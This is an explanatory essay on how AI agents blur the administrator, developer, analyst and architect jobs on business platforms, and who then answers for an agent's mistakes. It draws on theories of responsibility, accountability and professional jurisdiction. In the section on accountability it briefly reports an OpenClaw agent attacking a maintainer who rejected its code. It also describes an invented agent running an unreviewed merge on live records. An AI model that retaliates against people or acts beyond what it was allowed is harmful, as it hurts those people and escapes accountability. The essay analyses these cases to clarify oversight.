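# Who answers for an AI agent's mistake when job boundaries dissolve

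## Agents, the four jobs, and what it means to answer for a mistake

Large companies keep their customer records, orders and invoices on business platforms such as Salesforce, which handles sales and customer service, and SAP, which handles finance, logistics and personnel. These platforms need constant changes, including new rules, new reports and clean-ups of old data. Companies have usually split this work among administrators, developers, analysts and architects, which also made it clear who had to explain a change that went wrong. AI agents now let one person make such a change alone, from a single written instruction, so it is harder to say who has to answer for any damage. Part of the difficulty is that "agent", "role" and above all "responsible" each have several meanings.

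### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. If a chatbot writes a faulty script for deleting records, nothing happens until a person runs it, but an agent with access to the database can run the script itself. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) also note that chatbots often do harm through the people who act on their output, while agents can do it directly.

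Definitions of an agent vary, and Staufer and colleagues decline to choose among them. To enter their survey, a system had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions. Thirteen of the 30 systems automate business tasks inside companies. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of which jobs agents may affect, uses a stricter definition: an agent receives a goal, selects its own tools, and delivers finished work with no human stepping in. The survey also includes agents that plan together with the user and leave critical decisions to them. This difference matters a lot for responsibility, because the user of an agent that meets the stricter definition sees only the instruction and the result.

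Business platforms already offer something close to the strict version. In April 2026 Salesforce announced Headless 360, a set of tools that gives agents live access to a customer's data, workflows and business logic. A developer can describe in ordinary language what to deploy, and the agent deploys it. Salesforce concedes in the announcement that agents are "probabilistic, not deterministic", meaning that they do not behave the same way every time. The announcement is marketing, so although it is evidence that customers can now use agents this way, it is weaker evidence that most of them do.

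Staufer and colleagues use verbs such as "chooses" and "pursues" as shorthand for an agent's computation and attribute no intention to the software. Their caution matters more than usual in a discussion of fault.

### Administrator, developer, analyst, architect

The administrator configures the system and grants access to it. Salesforce's *Explore Career Options*, a guide for people considering work on the platform, lists supporting users and managing data and security as core tasks. According to SAP's *Target Groups*, the administrator of SAP's cloud platform also sets up separate areas for development, testing and live operation, and decides what each user may do in them.

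The developer writes code for whatever the platform's ready-made settings cannot do. According to Salesforce Ben, a trade site, developers also write tests along with the code and go over the requirements with the administrator, including questions of security and scale.

Analysts turn business needs into requirements. A training page from SAP says the business analyst studies the company's situation and works out from it what the IT department should build. SAP Press' *SAP Career Paths Explained* puts more emphasis on reporting and dashboards, but it also says analysts should know how a change in one department, such as sales, affects another, such as finance.

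The architect decides how the parts fit together. This is the most senior of the four jobs. Salesforce's career guide lists the usual experience as six to eight years, compared with two to five for the other three. In SAP's training material, an architect approves the major design decisions within a given area of the business. The same material has one person approve a change for live use and another install it.

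In real workplaces, these jobs can overlap. Salesforce notes that some organisations combine the administrator's job with others. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Software User Roles* (Unger, Valarini and colleagues, 2026), a study by SAP staff, reports that real users typically fit more than one of SAP's user types, and that interviewees expect AI to blur the boundaries between these types further. The study also distinguishes a job role, which is the work that colleagues expect of someone, from an access role, which is a bundle of permissions in the software. A person's job role and access role may not match. For example, someone trained as an analyst may hold an administrator's permissions, and the platform will let that person do whatever those permissions allow.

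### Five meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths. The word changes meaning almost every time. A storm can be responsible for a shipwreck only in the sense of having caused it, because a storm has no duty to the passengers and cannot be sued.

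*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems. The paper's categories, with accountability treated as a separate meaning, give five things people may mean when they ask who was responsible for an agent's mistake.

They may mean who or what *caused* the harm. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was a cause, not whether it was the main one. They borrow a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. By this test, an outcome normally has many causes, and software or a badly kept database can be one just as a person can.

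Or they may mean who had the *duty* to prevent it. Duties come with a role and exist before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues argue that a duty should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. An engineer who must both ship on Friday and guarantee safety may have conflicting duties through no fault of their own. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, lists some ways that assigning duties goes wrong: nobody has the duty, two people have it, or nobody has told the person who has it. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no duties, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

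*Accountability*, or "answering for" a mistake, is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It depends on an arrangement between people.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. In English-speaking legal systems, the usual basis for it is negligence. The person suing must show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong, even if the employer contributed nothing to the harm. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

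The last is *blame*, the judgement that a person or thing is at fault, whether or not it comes from a formal process. Porter and colleagues hold that people deserve blame only if they could have acted differently, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a standard of care others were entitled to expect. Colleagues, customers and newspapers do not always check those conditions before blaming someone.

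These meanings overlap, but establishing one does not establish the others. A person can cause harm without being at fault, or neglect a duty without anything going wrong. People still confuse these meanings. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because people associate it so strongly with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, as long as investigators remember that causing something is only one condition for liability or blame. Their point about logic is fair, but the NHS advice is about how people hear the word, and on that it seems more realistic.

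### Accountability as a relation

The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who wanted a test for whether European Union bodies were accountable at all and complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens deliberately defined accountability narrowly, as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

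The relation has three stages. The actor first tells the forum what happened and why. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt either the facts or the reasons. Finally, the forum passes judgment. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a disciplinary measure, or informal, such as a damaged reputation. They need not follow every time, but they must be possible, because for Bovens that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An auditor, for example, may have no power to punish anyone but can report to a body that does.

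This definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. A complete log of everything an agent did may help a forum, but nobody has to explain anything because a log exists, and the log has no effect if nobody in particular reads it. Praising someone as accountable is also different from holding them to account. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, separates accountability as a virtue, the quality we credit to a conscientious official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. Bovens wrote about public bodies, but the definition also fits a company, where a finance director who can summon a colleague, demand reasons and affect that colleague's next appraisal is a forum.

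An AI agent can explain its steps when asked, but *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI cannot be the actor in Bovens's definition, because nobody can sue or punish it and it cannot feel remorse. The paper also makes the stronger claim that some combinations of people, systems and institutions leave no one who could answer, and that no amount of effort will help until the combination changes. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent. One OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected the agent's code, and nobody could identify the person operating it. The researchers checked OpenClaw against 20 conditions that defeat accountability and found 17.

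A company is in a better position than that. It has employees and managers and is itself a legal entity, so someone could always take the actor's place, but the company has to determine which of them should.

### An invented case: the duplicate accounts

In this invented case, a wholesale company has traded for twenty years, and many of its customers appear on its platform two or three times under slightly different names. Sales staff keep calling the same people twice, so the company decides to merge the duplicates.

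Under the old division, four people handle the job. The analyst asks the sales and finance departments how to tell when two accounts belong to the same customer, and writes a rule that the accounts must share a tax number and a billing address. The architect looks for other systems that depend on account numbers, finds that invoicing does, and approves the rule on condition that invoices move with each merged account. The developer writes a script and tests it on a copy of the data. The administrator gives the script access to the live accounts and runs it, which leaves a record of four decisions, each under a different person's name.

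In the new version, one person, the builder, does all four jobs with an agent's help. The builder types a single instruction to merge the duplicate customer accounts. The agent searches for similar records, generates a matching rule, writes a script and runs it, using the builder's permissions. It merges 4,000 accounts. Of these, 310 belonged to separate customers with similar names, such as branches of one chain that pay their own bills, and invoices disappear in the merge.

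Under the old division of jobs, people could still avoid answering for a mistake. An analyst could write a bad rule, three colleagues could approve it with little scrutiny, and each of the four could then blame the other three. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to an outcome that no one of them seems to answer for it. A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top. It can pick any member to answer for all, which Bovens considers unfair except in small bodies that decide together. Or it can judge each individual by what that individual did. Bovens finds this last way the most just, but it requires someone to know who did what. The four names provided that information, so the finance director could ask the analyst about the rule and the developer about the test, and each would have had to defend a decision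 that was recognisably their own.

The builder is the only obvious person to name, but did not write the matching rule and may never have seen it. No one was responsible for running the test on a copy of the data, so it was skipped without anyone deciding to skip it. Other people also contributed to the result, including whoever allowed agents to act with a user's full permissions and the manager who let one person make the change without review. There are also more possible forums, and they want different things. A customer wants a correct account, the finance director wants the invoices back, an auditor wants to know why no second person checked, and a court, if the matter goes that far, will ask about duties and breaches. Does the builder answer to all of them for the 310 wrong merges, or only for typing one vague sentence? If only for the sentence, who answers for the rest?

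## How job boundaries decide who answers

In the invented example of merging duplicate accounts, the finance director could question the analyst about the matching rule because everyone in the company treated matching rules as the analyst's job, although no law required it. Sociologists call an occupation's recognised claim to control a kind of work its *jurisdiction*, and when the work goes wrong, others usually turn to the people who control it. Research on how occupations gain and lose jurisdiction helps explain who answers for mistakes, although most of it comes from hospitals and factories and predates AI agents.

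The best-known theory of jurisdiction comes from *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott's comparative history of professions in England, France and the United States. Earlier theorists had concentrated on a profession's outward forms, such as licences and codes of ethics. According to the thesis *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing*, Abbott was more interested in the content of the work, and saw occupations as always disputing who controls it.

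### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott borrows three terms from medicine to describe expert work. Diagnosis means classifying a problem, and treatment means acting on it. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right treatment is not obvious.

In the merge, the analyst made the diagnosis by working out how to tell that two records belonged to one customer. The architect's discovery that invoicing depended on account numbers was mostly inference. The developer and the administrator carried out the treatment. In the new version, the agent did all three, and the builder only complained that there were duplicates, which is closer to a patient's role than a doctor's.

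For Abbott, an occupation needs more than skill at a task to be a profession. Crafts control a technique, whereas professions control abstract knowledge, which lets them redefine a problem as their own. In one such move, which Abbott calls "reduction", an occupation argues that somebody else's task is just a case of something it already does. A manager who says software architecture is only a matter of writing good prompts is making this kind of argument.

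Occupations claim control over tasks in three arenas. In public opinion, an occupation seeks the right to do a task as it sees fit and to keep others out, and the resulting image of who does what typically lasts for decades. In law, it seeks formal control from legislatures, courts or administrative bodies. Legal boundaries last even longer, but they are crude, because the law treats all members of an occupation as identical and draws exact lines that may have little to do with real situations. In the workplace, the claim is simply about who may do which parts of the job and who supervises them, and people settle this largely by negotiation and custom, regardless of job descriptions.

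### Terms on which occupations share work

An occupation that wins a dispute outright has full jurisdiction, but as Abbott puts it, "there are only so many full jurisdictions to go around". Most disputes end in a compromise. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists the five kinds of compromise that Abbott distinguishes. The business software examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from Abbott.

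| Settlement | Terms | Example on a business platform |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One occupation controls the task | Only administrators may grant access to live data |
| Subordination | One occupation controls the work and others do parts of it under direction | Developers build to an architect's orders |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One occupation controls the knowledge but lets others practise | Architects write the standard for merging records, and any team may merge by it |
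| Division of labour | Occupations hold separate parts that depend on each other, as equals | The analyst writes the rule and the developer writes the script |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One occupation may interpret or partly modify what another does | Security staff comment on a change but cannot stop it |
| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | One team of administrators serves sales and another serves finance |

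Kroezen and colleagues used this list to compare how countries let nurses prescribe medicines, traditionally a doctor's task. They reviewed 124 publications and found that seven countries had introduced nurse prescribing, on very different terms. In independent prescribing, the nurse assesses the patient, diagnoses the condition and chooses the drug. In supplementary prescribing, a doctor diagnoses the condition and the nurse then prescribes in consultation with the doctor. Under a third scheme, a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes a protocol for a particular situation, and the nurse may supply only the medicines in that protocol.

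The review is about prescribing rights and does not follow up errors, but suppose a patient receives the wrong drug. An independent prescriber would answer for the whole decision. In supplementary prescribing, the doctor would answer for the diagnosis and the nurse for the choice of drug. Under a protocol, the team would answer for what it wrote and the nurse for any departure from it. The three schemes divide the work differently, but in each, people know in advance whom to ask. The builder and the agent have no comparable terms unless the company writes some.

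### Boundaries blur at work

Abbott thought that people at work depart from these terms. In organisations, especially overworked ones, the boundaries between occupations can disappear. Subordinates and neighbouring professionals pick up a "craft version" of a profession's knowledge, learning much of its diagnosis, inference and treatment without the theoretical training. Abbott calls this workplace assimilation. It happens partly because members of a profession vary in ability, and colleagues care more about what a person can do than about their credentials.

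In *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction*, Johannessen (2018) observed nurses in a Norwegian emergency clinic learning to work across the nursing-medical boundary, though the legal boundary remained much sharper. They learned by doing some physician-like work, discussing cases with colleagues, comparing their own assessments with what physicians later wrote in the patient records, and consulting medical reference works when deciding what to do.

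Johannessen's nurses gained knowledge they could use to defend a decision by repeatedly checking their judgement against a physician's. An administrator who has sat beside developers for five years learns some development in the same way, so software jobs were merging before AI. But a builder can now get a working script from an agent without learning anything about scripts, and then has little to say when the finance director asks why the script merged those accounts.

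*The Shape of General Hospital Nursing* criticises Abbott for giving too little weight to power. Abbott assumes that a profession that serves people badly will eventually lose out to competitors. The thesis argues that dominant professions can influence what counts as success or failure. This seems right, and it matters here because someone has to decide that a mistake was made before anyone can answer for it.

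### Who may call something a mistake

Everett Hughes, an earlier sociologist whose ideas Abbott developed, made that decision a subject of study. *Mistakes at Work* (Hughes, 1951) begins with the remark that a student of work learns about doctors by studying plumbers, because all occupations face some of the same problems, whatever their prestige. One of them is that a worker's routine consists of other people's emergencies, which Hughes saw as a persistent source of tension. A plumber sees burst pipes every week and knows that some repairs fail, but the customer has one flooded kitchen and takes a failed repair much harder.

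Hughes argues that people who run the same risks at work develop a shared view of which failures to expect. They defend their right to say what a mistake is and whether a colleague has made one, partly to protect themselves and partly because they think outsiders cannot tell bad work from bad luck. An experienced administrator might regard a few wrong merges in 4,000 as normal for old data, but a customer whose invoices have vanished will not.

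Charles Bosk spent eighteen months among surgeons at an American teaching hospital, and his *Forgive and Remember* (1979) describes how such a group judges its own members. The senior surgeons distinguished several kinds of error. A *technical* error happened when a trainee worked conscientiously but without enough skill, such as by tying a stitch that leaked. An error of judgement was a surgeon's choice of the wrong treatment. A *normative* error was a failure of duty, such as hiding a complication from the senior surgeon. Trainees could expect forgiveness for technical errors if they reported them quickly and did not keep repeating them. Normative errors could end a career in surgery, even when the patient came to no harm, because they suggested that the person was untrustworthy.

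*Are All Mistakes Equal?*, a chapter of the book *Just Culture*, stresses that "technical" and "normative" are ways of looking at someone's performance and do not exist "out there". A group has to apply them, and it is hard to say which group that would be for the builder. Developers may regard running an untested script on live data as a breach of duty. Analysts may think the real failure was that the builder didn't ask the finance department about branches of the same chain. Other builders may see only a vague instruction, which is a technical error and easy to forgive. Each of these judgments is defensible, and the builder doesn't fully belong to any of these groups.

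Bosk also found that in the hospital's conferences on deaths and complications, the senior surgeon publicly took responsibility for what had gone wrong, including trainees' errors. The senior surgeon had been a trainee, could do the operation, and had decided how much to let the trainee do. By contrast, a builder with an analyst's background may never have done a developer's or an architect's work, so the builder can accept responsibility for the agent's script without being able to judge it.

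### Drawings, machines and tickets

Beth Bechky's *Object Lessons* (2003) examines job boundaries within a company rather than in licensed professions. Bechky did fieldwork at a firm that made equipment for the semiconductor industry. Engineers designed and drew the machines, technicians built prototypes, and assemblers put together the machines for customers. The three groups used the drawings and machines to solve problems together, but also to contest who was in charge of what.

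The engineers' authority depended heavily on their control of the drawings, which were the official description of the machine. Technicians and assemblers often knew better how the parts fitted together, but that knowledge did not give them the engineers' authority over the design. Controlling an object therefore helped an occupation establish which work belonged to it and made its expertise look legitimate to everyone else.

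Software teams have objects of this kind too. The old version of the merge had a written rule, an approval with a condition attached, a script with its tests, and a record of the run. Each helped the next person do their part and showed who had claimed which decision. An agent can generate all four within minutes, including a requirements document that looks like an analyst's. A reader may assume from the document that an analyst considered the question, even though none did. Even a well-written document is therefore weaker evidence of who decided what than it used to be.

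### Jobs without a licence

Most software jobs require no licence, so a company can hire anyone as a developer. A certificate from Salesforce or SAP is evidence of training, not legal permission to practise. The public also has little idea how an administrator differs from an architect. Of Abbott's three arenas, law and public opinion therefore matter little here, and who answers for a mistake is decided almost entirely in the workplace.

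Job boundaries work through fairly mundane arrangements. A *ticket queue* is a list of requests, each assigned to a particular person or team, so it shows who accepted the job. *Code ownership* assigns parts of a program to particular people, who at many companies must approve any change to those parts. A *change board* is a committee that reviews changes before they go live. The board is the closest of the three to a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can demand reasons and refuse consent, and the person proposing the change has to appear before it.

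All of these can stop working without a change in the law or a decision to abolish them. Developers then keep their job title, but nobody has to consult them. A builder who gives an instruction straight to an agent doesn't need to open a ticket. The list of code owners may name people who have since moved to other teams. If agents produce changes much faster than before, a change board that meets once a week may start to approve them in batches, or the company may exempt "small" changes, a category that soon includes most of them.

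Nurse prescribing, by contrast, required governments to change the law, and countries also set legal, educational and organisational conditions. Kroezen and colleagues found that nurses seemed to gain wider prescribing rights where the motive was efficiency. Companies have the same motive for letting one person do four jobs, but they can do it by changing a setting.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), a paper on how AI may interrupt the training of new experts, similarly places software engineering among the more vulnerable fields because AI can take over many of its tasks, the work divides easily into pieces, and regulation is light compared with medicine. Strong professional associations and visible catastrophes help other fields maintain their standards. The paper is about the supply of expertise, but the same conditions probably also affect who answers for errors. An occupation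 with a regulator and a strong association can resist an employer who wants to drop an inconvenient check.

The contrast has limits. Some outside rules do apply to software work, such as when a system feeds a company's published accounts. *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) points out that employers also influence licensed professions more than they used to. A licence for developers would not by itself show who had approved a particular merge, but it would give the developer personal duties that a manager could not simply remove. Without a licence, a company can quickly weaken its own arrangements for who answers, although it can also repair them quickly if it notices.

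### Were these ever professions?

One might object that a theory of doctors and lawyers has little to offer here, because administrators and developers were never professionals in that sense. Furlano (2026) gives good grounds for this objection in *Do Professions Remain Analytically Distinct From Non‐Professional Occupations?*, arguing that professions are still set apart, above all, by a legally enforced monopoly. State licensing backs this monopoly, which lets professions keep outsiders out and hold on to higher income and status. Most software jobs lack even the weaker protection Furlano describes for accounting, where anyone may do the work but only registered members may use the title.

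Abbott's test is different, but it does not clearly support the comparison either. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of his book, quotes Abbott as saying that "many occupations fight for turf", while only professions use abstract knowledge to annex new areas. Architects might pass this test, since general principles of system design apply across platforms, but an administrator who knows one vendor's menus very well probably would not.

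The objection is right about the label "profession", but the argument about who answers for mistakes doesn't depend on it. Hughes included plumbers from the start, and the assemblers Bechky studied had no licence. *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing* suggests studying the whole system of work and not only the professions, partly because it is hard to say where professions end, and this is good advice for software jobs. If anything, the problem is worse for occupations that were never professions, because they have no legal boundary left when the workplace boundary goes.

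The four software jobs may not defend their boundaries, as a reader of Abbott might expect occupations under attack to do. Doctors have associations, legal privileges and public prestige to defend theirs with. The software jobs have far less, so their boundaries may give way with hardly any of the disputes in which people often spell out who is responsible for what.

### Redrawn or dissolved?

The rival prediction is that AI will move the boundaries between jobs without abolishing them. The history of nursing gives this some support. *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing* recalls that Hughes saw American doctors hand tasks down to nurses as medical technology developed. The nurses in turn handed simpler tasks to new groups of workers below them and spent more time supervising.

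*How professionals adapt to artificial intelligence*, a 2023 study of accounting and law firms, similarly found that professionals responded to AI by protecting their interests on several boundaries at once, sometimes in collaboration with other groups, and that this led to new kinds of professional work and services. The study concludes that AI is reconfiguring jurisdictions rather than ending the professions. This is evidence for the prediction, but it predates the current generation of agents and comes from two occupations with unusually strong legal and institutional defences.

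Abbott also considered the AI of the 1980s, expert systems that followed explicit rules. Abbott expected them to compete with professions that search large, fairly well-known bodies of knowledge under specified rules, and thought "constructive" work was safer. That forecast has held up poorly for software, where agents now do much of the constructive work.

Research on generative AI is newer and less settled. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a large British firm that tested when AI lets people from one occupation do another's tasks with the same speed and quality. The paper reports that AI helps less when a person's own knowledge is far from what the task requires, a limit it calls a wall. This favours the view that boundaries will survive in some form. But the administrator, developer, analyst and architect of one platform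 work quite close together, so the wall between them may be low. The experiment also measured people's performance with AI assistance, whereas an agent that delivers finished work requires less from its user and may make the wall harder to notice.

*Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) starts from Abbott's diagnosis, inference and treatment, and from the traditional assumption that expertise belongs to individual professionals. It sets out a research agenda, so it raises questions about what generative AI does to that assumption but does not yet answer them. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, which also draws on Abbott, discusses a more radical position. On this view, expertise consists partly of relations with colleagues and others who depend on the work, so no one could extract it from a person and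 put it into a machine. If so, an agent can take over the architect's task but leave vacant the architect's position as the person whom others consult, challenge and hold to a decision.

Employers may fill the gap with new jobs. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) predicts that software engineers will move from writing code towards overseeing it, and lists emerging specialisations such as "AI Workflow Engineer" and "AI Quality Guardian". It reports that job advertisements already put more weight on experience with AI tools and system-level design. It also calls for clear boundaries of human liability, which suggests that those boundaries do not exist yet. The advertisements show what employers want to hire for, but they don't show who can stop a change.

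"Redrawn" seems the better long-run guess, but it is only a guess. The reviewer of Abbott's book likewise notes that the theory can indicate where occupations will fight over work, but not who will win. The theory is also little help in predicting how long a settlement takes, and someone must still answer for mistakes made in the meantime. A new title alone will not settle who answers. If the wholesale company appoints an AI Quality Guardian who may only comment on the merge, that person has advisory jurisdiction, which Kroezen and colleagues describe as the weakest form of control. If the Guardian can hold back the merge until the matching rule makes sense, the finance director has someone to ask about the 310 accounts.

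## How agents are merging the four jobs

Real companies have moved partway towards having a single builder, as in the duplicate-accounts case. But people use "merging" to mean three different changes, and some have gone further than others.

*Tasks* overlap when people in different jobs do the same work, such as when an administrator gets an agent to write a script that a developer would once have written. *Titles* merge when an employer replaces two jobs with one that has its own vacancy, job description and pay. *Duties* move when responsibility for work passes from one person to another. A manager can reassign a duty openly, but a duty can also lapse. If the builder takes over a task and the developer never sees it, the developer stops checking it, and perhaps nobody has told the builder to check it instead.

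There is good evidence that tasks overlap, but most job titles have survived. Researchers know less about duties than about tasks or titles, though duties matter most in deciding who answers for a mistake.

### The same tasks in different hands

In *Salesforce Admin vs. Developer* (Morgan, 2026), former Salesforce administrator Tim Combridge describes trying to write triggers (code that runs automatically when a record changes) in that job and getting stuck on the basics. Combridge can now explain the context to Agentforce Vibes, Salesforce's coding agent, and ask it for the trigger.

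The best evidence beyond anecdotes comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, because it has records of what people did as well as their opinions. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year. Many employees said they were becoming "full-stack", meaning able to build every layer of a product, from the database to the screen. One engineer who normally worked on the parts of a product that users don't see built a complex user interface, and told the surprised designers that Claude had done it. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it.

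The transcripts support this. Debugging made up 51.5% of non-technical employees' use of Claude Code. Across the company, design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of use in six months, although most interviewees said they kept high-level design for themselves. These are shares of use, so they don't show how much design work Claude did in total.

The survey results may be biased, because Anthropic sells Claude, respondents were not anonymous, and keen users were probably more likely to reply. Anthropic also thinks the findings probably don't apply to other organisations yet. The change the survey describes is narrower than the one in the duplicate-accounts case. An engineer who builds an unfamiliar screen can probably still read the code, whereas an analyst using an agent may not be able to. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work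 to Claude, so most of this overlap between jobs happened under fairly close supervision. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the overlap has probably grown.

### Broader jobs and new specialists at SAP

The study by SAP staff is closer to the subject because it concerns a business platform. Between September and November 2025, Unger and colleagues interviewed 20 people, including machine-learning engineers, AI developers, designers and development architects. Each interview lasted about half an hour to an hour and covered how they used AI and how they expected it to affect their jobs.

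The researchers then held a 45-minute workshop for 24 developers, architects, consultants and product owners (the people who decide what a software team should build next). Participants wrote their current tasks on sticky notes, placed each note at a stage of a project, from planning to maintenance, and rated how far a human or an AI controlled the task. They did the same for the tasks they expected to have in future. In a short survey during the workshop, 19 people described their work in their own words and picked matching jobs from a list.

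This table gives a selection of the tasks that the study lists for each group.

| Group | Uses AI now for | Expects to use AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Architects | Coding, decisions, design suggestions | Coding, decisions, cutting costs |
| Developers | Coding, testing, documentation | Coding, feasibility analysis, troubleshooting |
| Product owners | Coding, testing, building agents | Managing systems, improving processes |
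| Consultants | Coding, architecture suggestions | Coding, testing, managing users and access |
| Data scientists | Coding, debugging | Coding, understanding the business |

All five groups already use AI for coding. Consultants also ask it for architecture suggestions and expect it to help them manage users and access, which is an administrator's core task. In the survey, respondents often ticked several development jobs or called themselves full-stack. On the business side, people commonly combined jobs such as product owner, project manager and "citizen developer" (someone who builds applications without being a professional programmer).

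Unger and colleagues call this trend role broadening and overlap. They also found a trend towards specialisation, because participants thought AI would create work that no existing job covers. People would have to coordinate several agents at once ("orchestration"), keep AI systems secure and within the law ("governance"), and go on reviewing what the systems produce.

The study leaves open whether these will become new jobs or extra tasks in old ones. This is probably the most important question it raises for accountability. If a company adds a little governance to five people's jobs instead of hiring a specialist, each of the five can reasonably assume that another is doing it.

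The researchers deliberately chose interviewees with a lot of AI experience, and the workshop participants had either used AI or said they were interested in it, so the participants were not typical employees. Unger and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and describe their results as tendencies. They defend the choice by citing research suggesting that people who know AI better make more realistic forecasts about it. That defence is fair for forecasts about tasks but weaker for forecasts about jobs, because managers decide how to divide jobs and an AI developer has no special knowledge of what managers will do. The lists of participants also include no administrators, so the prediction that AI will help consultants manage access comes from people who aren't currently responsible for it. Another possible source of bias is that SAP, like Anthropic, sells AI tools.

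Developers, architects and data scientists named several tasks that they did not expect to share with AI, while product owners and consultants named none. Unger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have found it hard to imagine future uses. Another possible explanation is that people notice AI's limits mainly in work they know well. If so, those who most need a technical colleague to check their work will be the least likely to ask.

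### How the second person's check disappears

An agent merges jobs by supplying a skill that someone lacks. That person no longer has to hand the work to a colleague, who would have had a chance to spot mistakes in it.

*Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the early part of this process. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI. In May and June 2025, the researchers interviewed 22 designers, engineers, product managers, user researchers and founders who had used vibe coding tools. Designers said they no longer had to wait for an engineer to code a prototype. They could describe a screen, try it, fix it with further instructions and show colleagues a working version. One participant said handovers and revisions that used to take weeks now took days. Another liked doing both the design and the code because "I avoid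 a lot of arguments".

Some of those arguments were useful. Paul Battisson, a Salesforce developer, described a common one to Morgan. An administrator wants to automate a process in Flow, Salesforce's visual automation tool, and a developer insists it needs code. The administrator is usually closer to the people who want the process, and the developer worries more about how it will behave at scale and who will maintain it. A builder with an agent can adopt the first solution it produces without hearing the case for the other.

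In the old version of the account merge, the developer had to read the analyst's matching rule to turn it into a script, and might have wondered whether two branches of the same chain could satisfy it. No one had asked the developer to review the rule. The check was a by-product of the handover, so it would not appear on any list of the company's controls, and the company could abolish it without knowing it existed.

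Everyday questions have a similar effect, because the colleague who is asked learns what is going on. One employee at Anthropic estimated that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster. However, about half of the interviewees said that collaboration in their team had not changed.

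An agent can do some of the checking itself. Participants in the vibe-coding study used AI to compare possible approaches and find errors, and a carefully instructed agent might well have asked about the branches. But they found that the tools sometimes produced code that did nothing or failed in unusual cases, and it took someone who knew the code to notice. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a clever proposal from Claude that only an experienced person would recognise as dangerous. Anthropic calls the wider problem the "paradox of supervision". People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it.

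Teams can keep formal review even when they hand less work to each other. Li and colleagues found that participants rarely used vibe coding for production, the live systems that customers and staff depend on. One product manager liked how a prototype looked but would not release it to a large audience without security checks and code review. Another participant complained that there was "no firewall" to stop bad AI code from reaching a live system. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people hand over less work early in a project, but much weaker evidence that unreviewed work goes live. The interviews also covered product teams, where an early version is often disposable. On a business platform, a builder may be working on real customer records from the first instruction.

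### Most titles have survived

Job adverts and staffing figures mostly don't show employers formally merging the four jobs. *The Definitive Guide to Salesforce Careers in 2026* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that only 2% of respondents to Salesforce Ben's salary survey held the title "AI Specialist". *AI Was Supposed to Create New Salesforce Jobs* (Morgan and Combridge, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 LinkedIn job listings that found just 72 vacancies for prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. Employers have mostly added the new work to existing jobs. They now expect administrators to know how to configure the platform by talking to an agent, and developers to know how to work with coding agents.

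Salesforce Ben also asks architects which role their team should hire next. In 2025, 19.9% chose a developer, nearly twice as many as chose any other role. *The Most Wanted Hire in Salesforce Teams Isn't a Developer Anymore* (Domingo, 2026) reports that the share choosing a developer fell to 8.4% in 2026, when "Prompt engineer / AI specialist" came first. The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 2025 survey did not offer that answer and less than one percentage point separated the top five answers in 2026. Domingo also points out that the survey measures what architects want, while job adverts measure what companies have agreed to pay for.

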